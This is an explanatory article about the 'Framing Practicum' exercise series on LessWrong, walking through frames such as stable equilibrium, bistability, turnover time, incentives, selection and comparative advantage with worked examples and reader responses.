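# Framing Practicum: John Wentworth's exercises for recognising equilibria, incentives and other patterns

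## What the exercises are and how one is done

*Framing Practicum* is a series of eleven exercise posts on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning, science and artificial intelligence. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), began it in August 2021 under the username johnswentworth, and other forum members continued it into 2022. Each post explains one idea from mathematics, economics or another technical field, then asks readers to come up with three examples that are new to them, which should take 15 to 30 minutes at most. Most of the ideas are ordinary textbook material that many readers will have met before, but the exercises add practice in spotting them outside the cases that textbooks use.

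### The series and its authors

The idea for the exercises grew out of daily discussions between Wentworth and Aysajan, another LessWrong user, who later wrote some of the posts. Four people, whom Wentworth thanks as Sisi, Eli, Adam and "especially Jacob", tested the first exercise and gave feedback. Wentworth adapted the rules from the Babble Challenges, a series of weekly prompts on the same forum. LessWrong's index of exercises, *Exercises / Problem-Sets*, dates the first challenge to 1 October 2020, when readers had to list fifty ways of sending something to the moon, and the last to 12 November, when they had to list a hundred ways to light a candle. By listing so many ideas, readers practised "babbling", the forum's slang for producing ideas without judging them. Throwing out the bad ones afterwards is called "pruning". Wentworth cut the number to three but required every item to be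 an instance of the same abstract pattern.

The contents page of *Framing Practicum* has the posts in this order:

| No. | Post | The idea in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stable Equilibrium | A system goes back to the same state after a small push |
| 2 | Bistability | A system settles into one of two states |
| 3 | Dynamic Equilibrium | The parts keep changing while their overall distribution holds steady |
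| 4 | Timescale Separation | Some changes are slow enough, next to others, to treat as fixed |
| 5 | Turnover Time | How long a system takes to replace its contents |
| 6 | Incentive | Rewards and penalties shape what someone does |
| 7 | Selection Incentive | What gets chosen or survives creates a pressure, whether or not anything wants to be chosen |
| 8 | Comparative Advantage | Parts of a system gain by specialising when they face different trade-offs |
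| 9 | Semistable Equilibrium | A resting point attracts from one side and repels on the other |
| 10 | General Factor | One variable influences a great many others |
| 11 | Dynamic Programming | One solves a problem of many stages by working backwards from the end |

Wentworth wrote Stable Equilibrium (9 August 2021) and Turnover Time (24 August). Aysajan wrote Incentive (27 August) and Selection Incentive (2 September), and opened both with thanks to Wentworth. DirectedEvolution (2021), in *Framing Practicum*, whom some readers call by an earlier username, AllAmericanBreakfast, added Semistable Equilibrium on 14 October. Wentworth called the new frame "bizarre", meaning it as praise, awarded the post $40, and said that later posts which met a "highly subjective quality bar" would probably earn money too. Wentworth also noticed that the hints at the end of the post were the wrong ones. DirectedEvolution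 had copied the format from Dynamic Equilibrium and forgotten to replace them, which suggests how closely the later authors followed the original. The last author to join was tailcalled (2022), in *Framing Practicum*, with General Factor on 14 February. That post jokingly credits Wentworth with being the general factor of the whole series.

### What a frame is

Wentworth gets much of the value of mathematics from what the series introduction calls framing tools, rather than from detailed calculations or elaborate models. A frame is an abstract pattern that, once recognised in a situation, suggests which questions to ask, which approximations to make and what to ignore. *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination*, another essay by Wentworth, adds that a frame also suggests how to split a problem into parts, and uses information theory as its main example.

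Before Claude Shannon worked out that theory at Bell Labs, engineers tied the design of a telephone line closely to the speech it had to carry. Shannon proved that they could treat the two separately. Engineers can measure the information in any message in bits, whether it is speech, text or video, and can measure the capacity of any channel in the same unit. A channel with a capacity of n bits will carry a message of about n bits, whatever its content. An engineer who has learned this frame asks how many bits per second a satellite link can carry and stops worrying about the peculiarities of the human voice. One team can work on the link and another on the encoding.

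Shannon's proof justifies the engineer in ignoring the voice. Without such a justification, a frame may be wrong. Wentworth says that a frame is correct exactly when its approximations are accurate and the things it leaves out are small or irrelevant. Even a correct frame can mislead someone who applies it to the wrong goal. If early scientists find that they can predict a sled's speed from its weight, the material of its underside, the material of the hill and the slope, they can ignore everything else when predicting speed. But an engineer who wants to bring ore down a mountain, and who considers only those four variables because they are convenient, may end up with a very fast sled that breaks.

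Richard Ngo, another AI researcher who writes on LessWrong, uses "frame" for something much larger. In *Meta-rationality and frames* (2023), Ngo roughly defines a frame as a cluster of mental entities and processes, including beliefs, habits, skills and desires. Ngo's examples include environmentalism, Darwinism, stoicism, patriotism and narcissism. A builder, an estate agent and a city planner who look at the same house have different frames in this sense, because each has a whole trained way of seeing it. Both writers call scientific paradigms frames, but their uses of the word otherwise differ greatly. Wentworth allows about half an hour for stable equilibrium, which is too little time to take up stoicism.

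### The template and the rules

Wentworth compares using a frame to a trigger-action pattern, a habit of the form "when I notice this, I do that". The trigger step is noticing that a frame applies to the case at hand, and the action step is asking the questions, or making the approximations, that go with it. Wentworth thinks the trigger step is harder. A student who reads the word "equilibrium" in an exam question knows at once which method to use, but outside the exam the student has to notice that the frame applies without being given the word.

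The posts all follow roughly the same plan. The author begins with a concrete picture, which for stable equilibrium is a marble in a bowl. DirectedEvolution uses the scene in *Rebel Without a Cause* where two young men race their cars towards a cliff, and tailcalled uses the effects of ageing on the body. The author then explains what to look for, restating the idea as signs that a reader could notice in an unfamiliar setting. The signs of a stable equilibrium are that the system returns to normal after someone pokes it, or that it stays suspiciously constant over the long run despite a lot of short-run noise. Next, the author lists questions worth asking once a reader has found the signs.

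The reader then starts the main task, the Challenge, which is to find three examples. This trains the trigger step. The Bonus Exercise trains the action step by having the reader apply the frame's questions to each of those examples. The task sometimes changes to suit the idea. In the *Framing Practicum* post on comparative advantage, for instance, readers also have to name the competing objectives in each example and the parts of the system that serve them.

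The examples must be new to the reader because old ones can come straight from memory. Someone who learned about equilibrium from market prices can write down "market prices" without recognising anything. To find a new example, they have to recognise the pattern in a different setting. This is harder for people who know the concept well. One reader, brummli, wrote that it was harder than expected not to reuse known cases, and that they had to avoid physics and markets altogether to feel they were discovering examples rather than remembering them.

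The examples need not be good, useful or even correct. The practice comes from searching for them, and people will search less if they must vouch for every idea before writing it down. Wentworth's own argument, in the first post, is that posting wrong things on the internet is frightening but also a very fast way to learn, and that most of the rules exist to make it less frightening.

An answer counts only if it has at least three examples. Readers put their answers inside spoiler tags, which hide the text until someone chooses to see it, so that later readers can think for themselves first. Comparative Advantage is the exception, because its author accidentally published it as an ordinary post instead of a question and dropped the requirement once responses had come in. Wentworth promised to upvote every complete answer by default, even if parts of it were wrong, and encouraged everyone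 else to do the same. He asked people commenting on others' answers to help make the promising ideas work and leave the weak ones alone. He would also delete comments that were not kind enough, even valuable ones, because he worried that people who were scorned for trying something difficult in public would learn not to leave their comfort zone again. Later authors kept these rules almost word for word.

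### One exercise from start to finish

A marble released partway up the side of a round bowl rolls around and comes to rest at the bottom. An equilibrium is a state in which a system stays if nothing disturbs it, and the bottom of the bowl is a stable equilibrium because the marble returns there after a small push. DirectedEvolution gives the textbook version in the comments on Semistable Equilibrium, which is that the velocity is zero at the equilibrium point and carries the system back towards it from both sides. In symbols, if the state x changes at rate f(x), then f is zero at the equilibrium, positive just below it and negative just above.

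The frame sorts everything that could happen to the marble into two groups. Pokes belong to the first group because they change where the marble is now but not where it will be in an hour. Tipping the bowl belongs to the second because it changes where the lowest point is. Bending the bowl also belongs there, as does giving the marble a static charge and holding another charged object nearby. A very hard push is an exception, since it can send the marble over the rim, and then the marble does not come back. Wentworth suggests sorting things this way when someone wants to change how a system behaves in the long run, or has seen such a change and wants to know the cause, because they can then ignore everything in the first group.

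One reader who took up the Challenge, habryka, offered the number of houses on fire in a metropolitan area. The number is generally around zero. When it goes up, firefighters bring it down again, and a fire too big for them eventually burns itself out. The example fits the pattern well because the count of burning houses is the state, an outbreak of fire is the push, and two separate mechanisms restore the count.

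habryka stopped there, but the Bonus Exercise is easy to do on this example with some invented numbers. Say that twelve houses catch fire on an average day and that each burns for two hours. That comes to 24 hours of burning per day, so on average one house is on fire at any moment. An arsonist who sets five fires in a night raises the count until the crews have dealt with them, and by the end of the week it is back to where it was. Now let the city close some of its fire stations, so that each fire lasts three hours. The average rises to one and a half, and it stays there for as long as the stations are shut. Better wiring would move it the other way, because fewer fires would start. A mayor who wants fewer burning houses next year should therefore look at the wiring and the stations and can disregard the arsonist, unless the arsonist is going to make a habit of it.

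habryka's second example, a very heavy rock, is shakier. The idea was that the rock is too heavy to change much, but being hard to move is not the same as coming back after a move. A commenter tested it by imagining changes to its weight. Cake the rock in mud, and the mud will fall or rub off until the rock weighs what it did before. Break a piece off, and the weight stays down. The return works from one side only, and a stable equilibrium needs both. The commenter proposed a car as a repair: it loses fuel and tyre rubber, and its owner puts them back.

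Other readers did the Bonus Exercise themselves, with mixed results. Richard Korzekwa chose the messiness of an apartment, which rises and falls but tends to return to "a little messy". Korzekwa guessed that it settles where the effort of cleaning a little more equals the benefit, minus the nuisance of having things put away where they are hard to find. This goes beyond listing influences because it suggests a remedy. Better storage should shift the balance permanently, since it makes both cleaning and finding things easier, whereas a single day of tidying should not. adamShimi considered a room with a thermostat and proposed either cooling the room faster than the heating could warm it or adding a source of heat that never stops. Both would work, but only by constantly overpowering the thermostat, when changing its setting would move the equilibrium itself.

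### Deciding what is inside the system

DirectedEvolution, who answered exercises before writing one, got stuck on the first post after starting by picking a theme with all its details and then looking for an argument that it was a stable equilibrium. One theme was hunger. A person starts with a full plate and eats until it is empty, which looks like a resting state. But the person might leave some of the food, and will in any case wash the plate and fill it again tomorrow. Every detail seemed to count for or against the example, and there was no obvious way to decide.

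DirectedEvolution found the task much easier after realising that the person building a model chooses what to include in it. If the system excludes cooking and digestion and includes only the food already on the table, lunch has a stable equilibrium of empty plates and full bellies. This version suits someone planning a picnic, who doesn't want to carry half-eaten food home. A restaurant owner has to keep food in stock at all times, so that model includes deliveries and cooking, and its equilibrium is a stock that stays level while food passes through it. DirectedEvolution concluded that it is better to build a model up from the few elements that matter for its purpose than to start with everything and try to pare it down.

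In reply, Wentworth pointed out that the choice matters most when a system contains several processes that settle at different speeds. A commodity price has a short-run equilibrium, which balances near-term supply and demand, and a long-run equilibrium, because high prices lead people to start businesses and low prices lead them to close businesses. An economist who studies the short run treats those openings and closures as exogenous, or outside the system, and takes the number of businesses as given. To study the long run, the economist has to include them in the system.

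The burning city example requires the same decision. After a fire destroys a whole district, the number of houses on fire returns to zero within days, so by that measure the system has recovered. The number of houses standing may also recover, but only over years and only if the model includes the builders.

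## Kinds of equilibrium, and how fast systems settle

Anyone who says that a system such as the burnt city goes back to normal also has to say how long that takes. Two of Wentworth's frames, turnover time and timescale separation, deal with this. Other frames cover systems with two resting states, or systems whose parts never come to rest.

### Bistability

A marble left alone in a double bowl, with a hump in the middle, eventually ends up at one of two low points. A system with two stable equilibria is bistable. Wentworth's favourite examples, in *Framing Practicum: Bistability*, come from digital electronics. A signal buffer makes low voltages lower and high voltages higher, for example turning 1 V into 0.01 V and 4 V into 4.99 V. Without buffers, a 5 V signal would sag to 4 V and then 3 V as it passed through successive gates, until a high signal looked no different from a low one. A latch,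 one of the basic memory elements in a computer, works like a double bowl where a circuit can read which side the marble is on and an input signal can push it to the other side.

The post has no equations, but its marble behaves like dx/dt = x − x³, where x is the marble's position and dx/dt its velocity. The velocity is zero at −1, 0 and 1. It is 0.375 at 0.5 and −1.875 at 1.5, so the marble moves towards 1 from either side. The motion around −1 is the mirror image. A marble placed exactly at 0 would stay on top of the hump, but the slightest push would send it further and further away, so 0 is an unstable equilibrium. Any marble that starts above 0 therefore finishes at 1, and any that starts below 0 finishes at −1. The marble's position much later still shows which side it started on, so the system stores one bit of memory.

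A system with a single stable equilibrium loses that bit, because it returns to the same state whatever anyone wrote to it. Wentworth says that bistability is "usually" necessary for storing discrete information without loss, and the working memory of an ordinary computer shows why he qualifies the claim. This memory, called DRAM, holds each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the capacitor's only resting state is empty. DRAM keeps its data because other circuits on the chip read and rewrite every bit, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds, and the circuits that do the reading are themselves bistable.

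A higher hump makes a bit harder to write, because the input has to supply more energy to push the marble over, but it also makes the bit last longer, because random noise is less likely to push it over. Designers of magnetic memory, which stores each bit as the direction in which a tiny magnet points, face this tradeoff. *A Perspective on Electrical Generation of Spin Current* (2022) explains that the energy barrier between the two directions governs both how long the data last and the smallest current that can write them. According to *A quasi-analytical model for energy-delay-reliability tradeoff studies during write operations* (2012), a bit that has to last ten years needs a thermal stability above 60, meaning a barrier more than 60 times the typical energy of random heat. The current and the time needed to switch the magnet rise in proportion to thermal stability.

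The expected time before heat flips a bit grows exponentially with the barrier. Raising the stability from 60 to 66 takes about a tenth more current and makes the bit last about 400 times as long (e⁶ is 403). The same arithmetic explains the figure of 60. If heat makes a billion attempts a second to flip the magnet, as is usually assumed, a single bit needs a stability of only 40 to last ten years. A chip with a billion bits needs about 61, because any of those bits could flip.

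The main question about a bistable system is how large a disturbance will move it from one state to the other. Knowing this also lets an investigator ignore causes that are too small. One reader applied the idea to forensics. A living body repairs small injuries, so someone investigating a death should look for something big enough to overwhelm the repairs. Another reader gave the example of a sect, which is easy to join and very hard to leave, so leaving takes a much larger disturbance than joining.

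A third reader used the broken-windows theory of crime, in which disorder leads to more disorder, to predict that if neighbourhoods are bistable, most should have either low or high crime, with few in the middle. This is a good test, but a theory could pass it and still be wrong, because things can cluster in two states for other reasons. Bottles, which two readers suggested, are usually either full or empty. The empty state is a fair example of a stable state, since somebody usually finishes a nearly empty bottle and throws it in the recycling. But nobody tops up a full bottle after the first sip, and it stays full only because it may go unopened for weeks.

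### Semistable equilibrium

A system near a semistable equilibrium moves towards it from one side and away from it on the other. A marble in a double bowl would behave this way if the hump moved sideways until it met one of the low points. DirectedEvolution brought the idea into *Framing Practicum* from a textbook on differential equations. It raises the question of how close the system is to the point of no return, because a nudge that makes no difference far from that point can tip the system over near it. DirectedEvolution also asks whether some other disturbance might bring the system back.

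In the cliff race from *Rebel Without a Cause*, the first driver to jump out of his car is the chicken. Jim gets out in time, but Buzz catches his jacket on the door handle and goes over the cliff. DirectedEvolution suggests that the cliff slows the racers down as they approach it, and that Buzz speeds up again on the far side. The example fits only loosely, because the drivers have strapped their accelerators down and the cars do not slow at all. A reader, Nemoto, suggested traffic lights, which work better. Drivers slow down as they approach a red light and stop at the line, but a driver who has been pushed into the junction needs to get out of it.

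Wentworth's answers to the exercise were a bullet hitting armour, a student deciding whether to persist with a subject, and a business that has to survive until it makes a profit. Each involves a barrier, and whatever gets past it keeps going. DirectedEvolution enjoyed the examples but compared them to a ball rolling uphill, which does not reliably stop at the top. In a semistable equilibrium, the system's own forces bring it to the threshold and stop it there. Bistability seems to describe Wentworth's examples better, because each has a hump with a different outcome on either side.

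Wentworth had a more basic objection, which was that the textbook version "should basically-never happen". Change the conditions even slightly, and there will be either two equilibria or none. Nobody in the discussion wrote out an equation, but dx/dt = x² + e shows what Wentworth meant, with e as a small error in the conditions:

| Value of e | Where the velocity is zero | What happens |
|---|---|---|
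| 0 | At 0 | Anything below 0 rises towards it, and anything above 0 escapes upwards |
| −0.01 | At −0.1 and 0.1 | The lower point is stable and the upper one unstable |
| 0.01 | Nowhere | Everything moves upwards for ever, slowing down near 0 |

Only the first row has a semistable equilibrium, and it requires e to be exactly zero. Koch and Nandan (2026) use the same equation in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* and agree that such points are fragile, since an arbitrarily small change to the system alters the whole pattern of movement.

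DirectedEvolution replied that this is right for fast systems and for the exact point of zero velocity, but that the last part of the approach can take a long time and pushes big enough to carry something across may be rare, so people can often find things at or near the equilibrium. The mathematics gives this reply more support, because a system still slows down near where an equilibrium used to be. Mathematicians call this effect a ghost, and *Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns* (Zheng, Beck and colleagues, 2024) studies it. When e is positive, the time a system takes to come up from far below 0 and disappear far above it is π/√e. That is about 31 units of time when e is 0.01 and about 314 when e is 0.0001. The system spends most of that time close to 0, so someone who looked at a random moment would probably find it almost at rest. Koch and Nandan point to evidence of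 ghosts in shallow lakes, in neurons and in other cells.

A ghost still requires e to be small, and the delay grows slowly as e shrinks. Making the delay ten times as long requires e to be a hundred times closer to zero. So Wentworth is right that exact semistability takes a coincidence, and DirectedEvolution is right that a system can linger around such a point, but only if it is already close to the coincidence.

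Another reader, Amarko, found a version of the frame that does not depend on luck, which is to look for a stable equilibrium with an unstable one just beyond it. That is the second row of the table. Amarko's example is a neutron star, where nuclear forces push outwards against gravity. The star survives a small squeeze, but past a certain compression gravity wins and it collapses into a black hole. This version also gives the question about the point of no return a definite answer. When e is −0.01, the system rests at −0.1 and can take any upward push smaller than 0.2. (Amarko thought that the exact case was impossible because it is "non-differentiable", meaning that its curve has a kink or a break. The curve x² has neither, and the trouble is the one that Wentworth identified.)

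### Dynamic equilibrium and turnover time

In habryka's example of the burning city, the number of houses on fire stays about the same, but different houses are burning each week. Wentworth calls this a dynamic equilibrium, in which the parts of a system keep changing while their overall distribution holds steady. The standard example is a box of air. The molecules move constantly, but the number in the upper-left quarter hardly changes because molecules enter it about as fast as they leave. Someone using the frame asks how fast parts enter and leave each state, and what distribution would make the two rates balance. To see whether the balance is stable, they also ask how the rates change when a state holds fewer parts than usual. If more parts then enter than leave, the number recovers.

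Wentworth applies the same idea to forecasts. Dirty dishes pile up until he runs the dishwasher, then pile up again, so the dishes themselves never reach an equilibrium. But his forecast for the kitchen in 100 days is practically the same as his forecast for 101 days, because he does not know on which days he will have run the dishwasher. Probability flows between the states "clean" and "dirty" as molecules flow between the quarters of the box.

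Turnover time gives a rough estimate of how quickly a dynamic equilibrium recovers from a disturbance. Cells constantly break down their proteins and build new ones, which stops damaged proteins from accumulating. If a burst of radiation damages many proteins at once, the proportion of damaged ones should return to normal in about the time the cell takes to replace a typical protein. Wentworth offers this as a Fermi estimate, a quick calculation of the order of magnitude. Recovery might be faster if the cell responds to the damage by speeding up replacement, or slower if the radiation also damaged the machinery that replaces proteins, but a biologist should still be able to use the estimate to judge whether to wait for minutes or months.

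One reader estimated the turnover time of the water in Lake Constance. The lake holds 48 km³ and takes in about 370 m³ a second, so the inflow takes about four years to equal the lake's volume. If the lake is well mixed, the outflow carries away old and new water together, so about 37% of the original water, and of any pollutant dissolved in it, would remain after one turnover time. About 9% would remain after ten years.

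Dividing an amount by a flow is also a good way to catch mistakes, including one that two commenters on the dynamic equilibrium post missed. They were trying to work out why red blood cells dominate the body's cell turnover. A paper they had found estimated that the body replaces 330 billion cells a day, about 200 billion of them red blood cells. One commenter had thought the body contained only 30 billion red cells, which would mean replacing each of them almost seven times a day. After rechecking the units, this commenter raised the number to almost 3 trillion, and the other said that resolved the confusion. But 3 trillion cells, replaced at 200 billion a day, would last only 15 days each, and the second commenter had already recalled, correctly, that red cells last for months. If each lasts about 120 days, the body must contain about 24 trillion of them, which is close to the usual modern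 estimate.

Turnover time is a good guide to recovery time mainly when the parts turn over independently of one another. In very thin air, molecules seldom collide, so a pulse of extra air on one side of a box spreads about as fast as single molecules wander across. In dense air, molecules push one another, and the pressure evens out long before they have changed places. Wentworth gives no figures, but in a box of ordinary air one metre wide, a pressure wave crosses in about three thousandths of a second, whereas a molecule in still air would take several hours to drift across. Using the turnover time to predict how long the pressure takes to even out would therefore give an answer millions of times too long.

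A reader's example of students in a school year fails the same condition for a different reason. The students all leave on the same day, so the recovery time depends on when a disturbance begins. If an unusually rowdy group arrives in September, the class will be rowdy until the following summer, but a group that transfers in during May is gone within weeks. The reader gave a turnover time of one year, which a commenter found a natural fit, but one year is only the longest the recovery can take.

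### Timescale separation

Wentworth decides how to treat a system by comparing the time it takes to settle with the timescale the observer cares about. A system that settles much more slowly can be treated as constant, even though it is out of equilibrium. For example, a piece of iron in the sea will eventually rust through, but a swimmer who passes it sees no change. A system that settles much faster can be treated as always in equilibrium, even if the equilibrium itself slowly shifts. When someone pushes a wheelbarrow, the handle compresses slightly and a wave of pressure runs through the frame to the load and back. The wave dies down in a fraction of a second, so the person pushing feels only a steady force.

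Many systems approach equilibrium at a rate proportional to the remaining gap, and Wentworth recommends using the half-life to measure how fast they settle. A hypothetical system with a half-life of 10 minutes closes about 1% of the gap in 10 seconds, so it can be treated as constant during a ten-second task. After an hour, or six half-lives, about 1.6% of the gap remains, so the system can be treated as settled for most purposes. Over 10 minutes, it closes half the gap, so neither approximation works.

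An object can have a different equilibrium at each timescale. One reader described a cup on a table. From moment to moment, friction holds it in place. Over seconds, the reader may take a sip and put the cup down somewhere else on the table. Over minutes, the cup tends towards being empty, because the reader often leaves it for a while before refilling it. Over hours, it may be in the dining area or with the dirty dishes. Someone who wants to know how much is left to drink can ignore the first and last of these processes.

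adamShimi, who did most of the early exercises, also listed two cases where the frame did not help, and thought these almost as important as the successes. One was a chess move, which adamShimi had earlier offered as an example of bistability, because a piece can stand anywhere on the board but the game counts only which square it is on. According to adamShimi, the separate states here come from ignoring small differences in position, so nothing is settling and there is no speed to compare. This is mostly right. Another reader did say that they would want to nudge a piece that overlapped two squares fully into one of them, which is a real process of settling, but the game would be the same without it.

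The other case was jazz improvisation, where the notes are always different but follow the same sequence of chords. adamShimi excluded it because the sequence, which stays the same, already contains movement. Jazz does have a settling time of a sort, since a soloist who gets lost can usually find the place again within a few bars. But the soloist returns to a cycle of changing chords, so the music never reaches a state that a listener could treat as fixed.

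### The complaint that real systems never get there

"Solve for the equilibrium" is a popular instruction among people who like economics. The phrase gets 216 search results on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen's blog. In one, Cowen asks readers to solve for the equilibrium if Han Kuo-yu, then a candidate in Taiwan, wins the general election and calls for peaceful reunification with China. The LessWrong post *Cult of equilibrium* complains that people now repeat the phrase without thinking. Solving for the equilibrium shows where a system would end up after one action if nobody intervened again, but in the systems the post's author meets every day, people see a short-term result and make corrections before any equilibrium sets in.

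Part of the disagreement is over what "equilibrium" means. The post's examples include rust, aircraft and the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by betraying the other, although both would prefer that neither did. Mutual betrayal is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This does not imply that the players would return to it after a push, as a marble does. Pangallo, in *Equations vs. Maps*, surveyed economists on what equilibrium means and found no consensus. Some said that it depends on the problem and has no general meaning, while others gave general definitions that may contradict one another.

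*Cult of equilibrium* points out that the chemical equilibrium of a steel tool is a pile of rust, yet the tool is still useful. Timescale separation easily accounts for this. Wentworth would agree, since he used rusting iron as his main example of something to treat as constant. A carpenter who will replace a chisel long before it rusts away has no reason to solve for its chemical equilibrium.

The post's best example is the modern fighter plane. Its airframe is unstable, which makes it very manoeuvrable, and its computers keep it flying by making thousands of small corrections every second. Those corrections are much faster than anything the pilot does, so the pilot can treat the plane and its computers together as a stable system. The danger is that the pilot, or whoever maintains the plane, then forgets about the computers. *Cult of equilibrium* accepts systems that need constant correction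 if people know that the system is unstable, a mechanism exists to correct it, and someone provides the resources that mechanism needs. DRAM meets all three conditions only while the power is on, and it loses its data when the power is switched off.

The complaint is strongest when the corrections come about as often as the system settles. If someone switches the equilibrium of the earlier system, with its half-life of 10 minutes, between 0 and 1 every 10 minutes, the system covers half the distance to each new target before the target moves, and it ends up swinging between one third and two thirds. A government that revises a policy every three years, in a market that needs about three years to adjust, is in the same position, and has to work out how the market will move as well as where it would settle. One commenter on *Cult of equilibrium* suggested that people who use the phrase may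 often mean something narrower, that the market will adjust faster and further than the regulator expects, leaving no time for a correction. Anyone who claims this should be able to estimate how long the market takes to adjust and how long the regulator takes to make a correction.

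## Incentives, selection, comparative advantage and two later frames

Aysajan introduced incentives with the example of crop price guarantees in India. At the start of each sowing season, the Indian government announces guaranteed prices for rice, wheat, cotton and certain other crops. If the market price falls below the guarantee, government agencies buy a farmer's whole crop, as long as it meets a minimum quality standard, and they pay nothing extra for better quality. Aysajan explained that farmers with good crops mix in small stones, or leftovers from earlier years, to have more to sell. If inspectors accepted wheat with up to 2% foreign matter, for example, a farmer with ten tonnes of clean wheat could add about 200 kilograms of gravel and sell it at the price of wheat.

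### Incentives

LessWrong's page on *Incentives* describes an incentive as a motivating factor, such as money, the risk of legal sanctions or social feedback. In Aysajan's more abstract version, a system "wants" some resource and can get more of it for some actions than for others. Someone who spots an incentive should ask which actions earn the reward, including any that nobody meant to encourage. For example, when some American states offered cash or lottery prizes for Covid-19 vaccinations, a person who badly needed money might have faked their vaccination status to collect twice.

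Looking for unintended actions often suggests a fix as well. If the Indian agencies paid only for the weight of sound grain in each load, farmers would earn nothing for gravel. If the agencies also paid more for better grain, farmers would have a reason to grow it.

One reader used "wants" in the loose sense that its quotation marks allow, and gave an aqueduct as an example. Water "wants" to flow downhill, so the builders make their channel the fastest way down, and a leak is an unintended way for the water to get what it "wants". The same reader suggested a coffee filter, which "rewards" particles for being small. A microorganism could cheat by eating its way through, and a weakly soluble salt could cheat by dissolving and re-forming on the other side.

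### Selection incentives

A company's founder may want to send people into space or build cars that most people can afford, but the company's survival depends on its profits. The companies that survive therefore tend to be profitable, whatever their founders wanted. Aysajan calls this a selection incentive. It can arise wherever people choose things by some criterion, or some things grow and others die.

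Incentives require someone to want the reward, but selection does not. Gravel gets into the wheat because farmers want money. Profitable companies would take over an industry even if no founder cared about profit, because the others would close. When the reward changes, people responding to an incentive start to behave differently, whereas selection can change the mix of people while everyone carries on as before.

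By this test, the coffee filter is a case of selection, since no particle shrinks to get through. The aqueduct is a case of neither selection nor incentives, because water has no goals and the aqueduct doesn't sort it. The same water takes a new course when someone changes the slope. Treating the slope as an incentive does little harm, because checking for leaks is still good advice, but gravity already explains everything the water does.

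Another reader's example, about sales jobs, shows why the distinction matters. Companies hire a lot of young people for these jobs, and many of them sell too little and leave. Those who stay tend to be the ones who make the product sound better than it is, including some who believe what they say. A manager who sees this as an ordinary incentive might give the staff a talk about honesty, which would not affect those who are already sincere. Taking back the commission when a customer returns the product would work better, because it changes who can make a living at the job.

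The same reader owns several pairs of flip-flops and usually wears the handiest pair, which is usually the one worn last. Wearing a pair therefore makes the reader more likely to wear it again, so the choice is bistable even though flip-flops have no goals. Another reader suggested builders' estimates, which are a less clear case. If planners knowingly promise an early finish to win a contract, that is an ordinary incentive. If the planners were honest but customers kept hiring the most optimistic ones, selection would also produce estimates that are too early.

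*Unconscious Economics*, a LessWrong essay, describes three ways an incentive can change behaviour. People may respond to it deliberately, they may drift without noticing towards whatever has been rewarded before, or the incentive may change who succeeds. Its author suspects that drift and selection matter more than deliberate choice, although economics courses cover them much less. This would answer the common objection to economics that most people have too much integrity, or too little cunning, to maximise whatever they are paid for. Even if that were true of every video maker on a site that pays by the view, those who naturally favour lurid titles would still get more views and influence, and the others would move towards such titles each time they repeated what had worked.

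A commenter objected that YouTube can adjust its recommendations to punish misleading titles. The author replied that the argument was from first principles and made no empirical claim about YouTube. The reply is reasonable but leaves open how large the effect is anywhere. Other commenters pointed out that economists and social scientists including Armen Alchian, Jon Elster and David Friedman had made similar arguments. Friedman also stressed imitation. A child whose uncle has grown rich and popular through burglary may take up burglary too, without checking the penalties. The essay's author later agreed that the essay should have included imitation as a core mechanism. Imitation falls between the incentive and selection frames, because the child wants the uncle's life but relies on the uncle's success as a guide instead of calculating the payoff.

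Economists have measured the selection effect in at least one case. *Incentives and Selection* (Castro-Pires and Georgiadis, 2026) describes a well-known study by Edward Lazear of Safelite, an American company that repairs windscreens. Lazear found that productivity rose by 44% when Safelite stopped paying its installers by the hour and began paying them by the job. About half of the gain came from existing installers working harder, and the other half from more productive people joining. This supports taking selection seriously, but doesn't show that it matters more than effort.

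Castro-Pires and Georgiadis also prove that stronger incentives can make selection worse, which happens when the number of unskilled applicants grows by a larger percentage than the number of skilled ones. Suppose a company has 60 skilled applicants and 40 unskilled ones, and a new pay scheme attracts 15 more skilled people and 12 more unskilled. The skilled group grows by 25% and the unskilled group by 30%, so the skilled share falls from 60% to 59%. This can happen even if the scheme benefits skilled workers more, because they may have better jobs elsewhere and stay in them. An observer using the frame to predict whom a company will attract therefore needs to know what else those people could be doing, as well as what the company rewards. The company itself can more easily check the effect on selection by seeing whether a larger share of applicants now passes its screening test.

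### Comparative advantage

Economists usually explain comparative advantage with two countries that both want to be richer. The version in *Framing Practicum* has a single company, Fruit Co, whose orchards want nothing. By replacing its least productive banana grove, the Xenia orchard can grow one more unit of apples at a cost of half a unit of bananas. At Yuma, one more unit of apples costs a whole unit of bananas. Both orchards can also switch in the other direction at the same rates, so the company can do this:

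| Orchard | Change in apples | Change in bananas |
|---|---|---|
| Xenia | +1 | −0.5 |
| Yuma | −1 | +1 |
| Company total | 0 | +0.5 |

Fruit Co has half a unit more bananas and just as many apples. Economists call this a Pareto gain, meaning more of one thing and no less of anything else. The gain comes entirely from the difference between the two trade-off ratios, regardless of which orchard grows more fruit overall. One reader applied this to laboratories. The head of a lab may be better at bench work than any graduate student, but an hour at the bench takes an hour away from planning research, which the students can't do.

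With more fruits and more orchards, the company can compare any two sites on any two fruits. These are the ratios at which each site can exchange one fruit for another:

| Orchard | Apples | Bananas | Coconuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenia | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Yuma | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Zion | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Xenia can give up one apple and grow three more coconuts. Zion can replace the apple by giving up one coconut, so the company gains two coconuts. The gain is larger with bananas, because Xenia can grow six more coconuts for every banana it gives up, and Yuma can replace that banana by giving up two coconuts, which leaves the company with four more. Shifting banana and coconut production between Yuma and Zion gains nothing, because both give up two coconuts for each banana they grow.

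According to the post, no gain is possible if the ratios are equal or if a site has already specialised as far as it can. If Zion grows only apples, it has no coconuts left to give up, so the trade with Xenia is impossible. A reader objected that Zion could still replace its apples with something else. That is true, and the post should have said that full specialisation blocks trades in one direction only. With the ratios above, though, a trade in the other direction would lose coconuts overall, because Zion would gain one by giving up an apple and Xenia would lose three by replacing it. The trade would be worthwhile only if another orchard could grow apples by giving up fewer coconuts than Zion, say half a coconut per apple.

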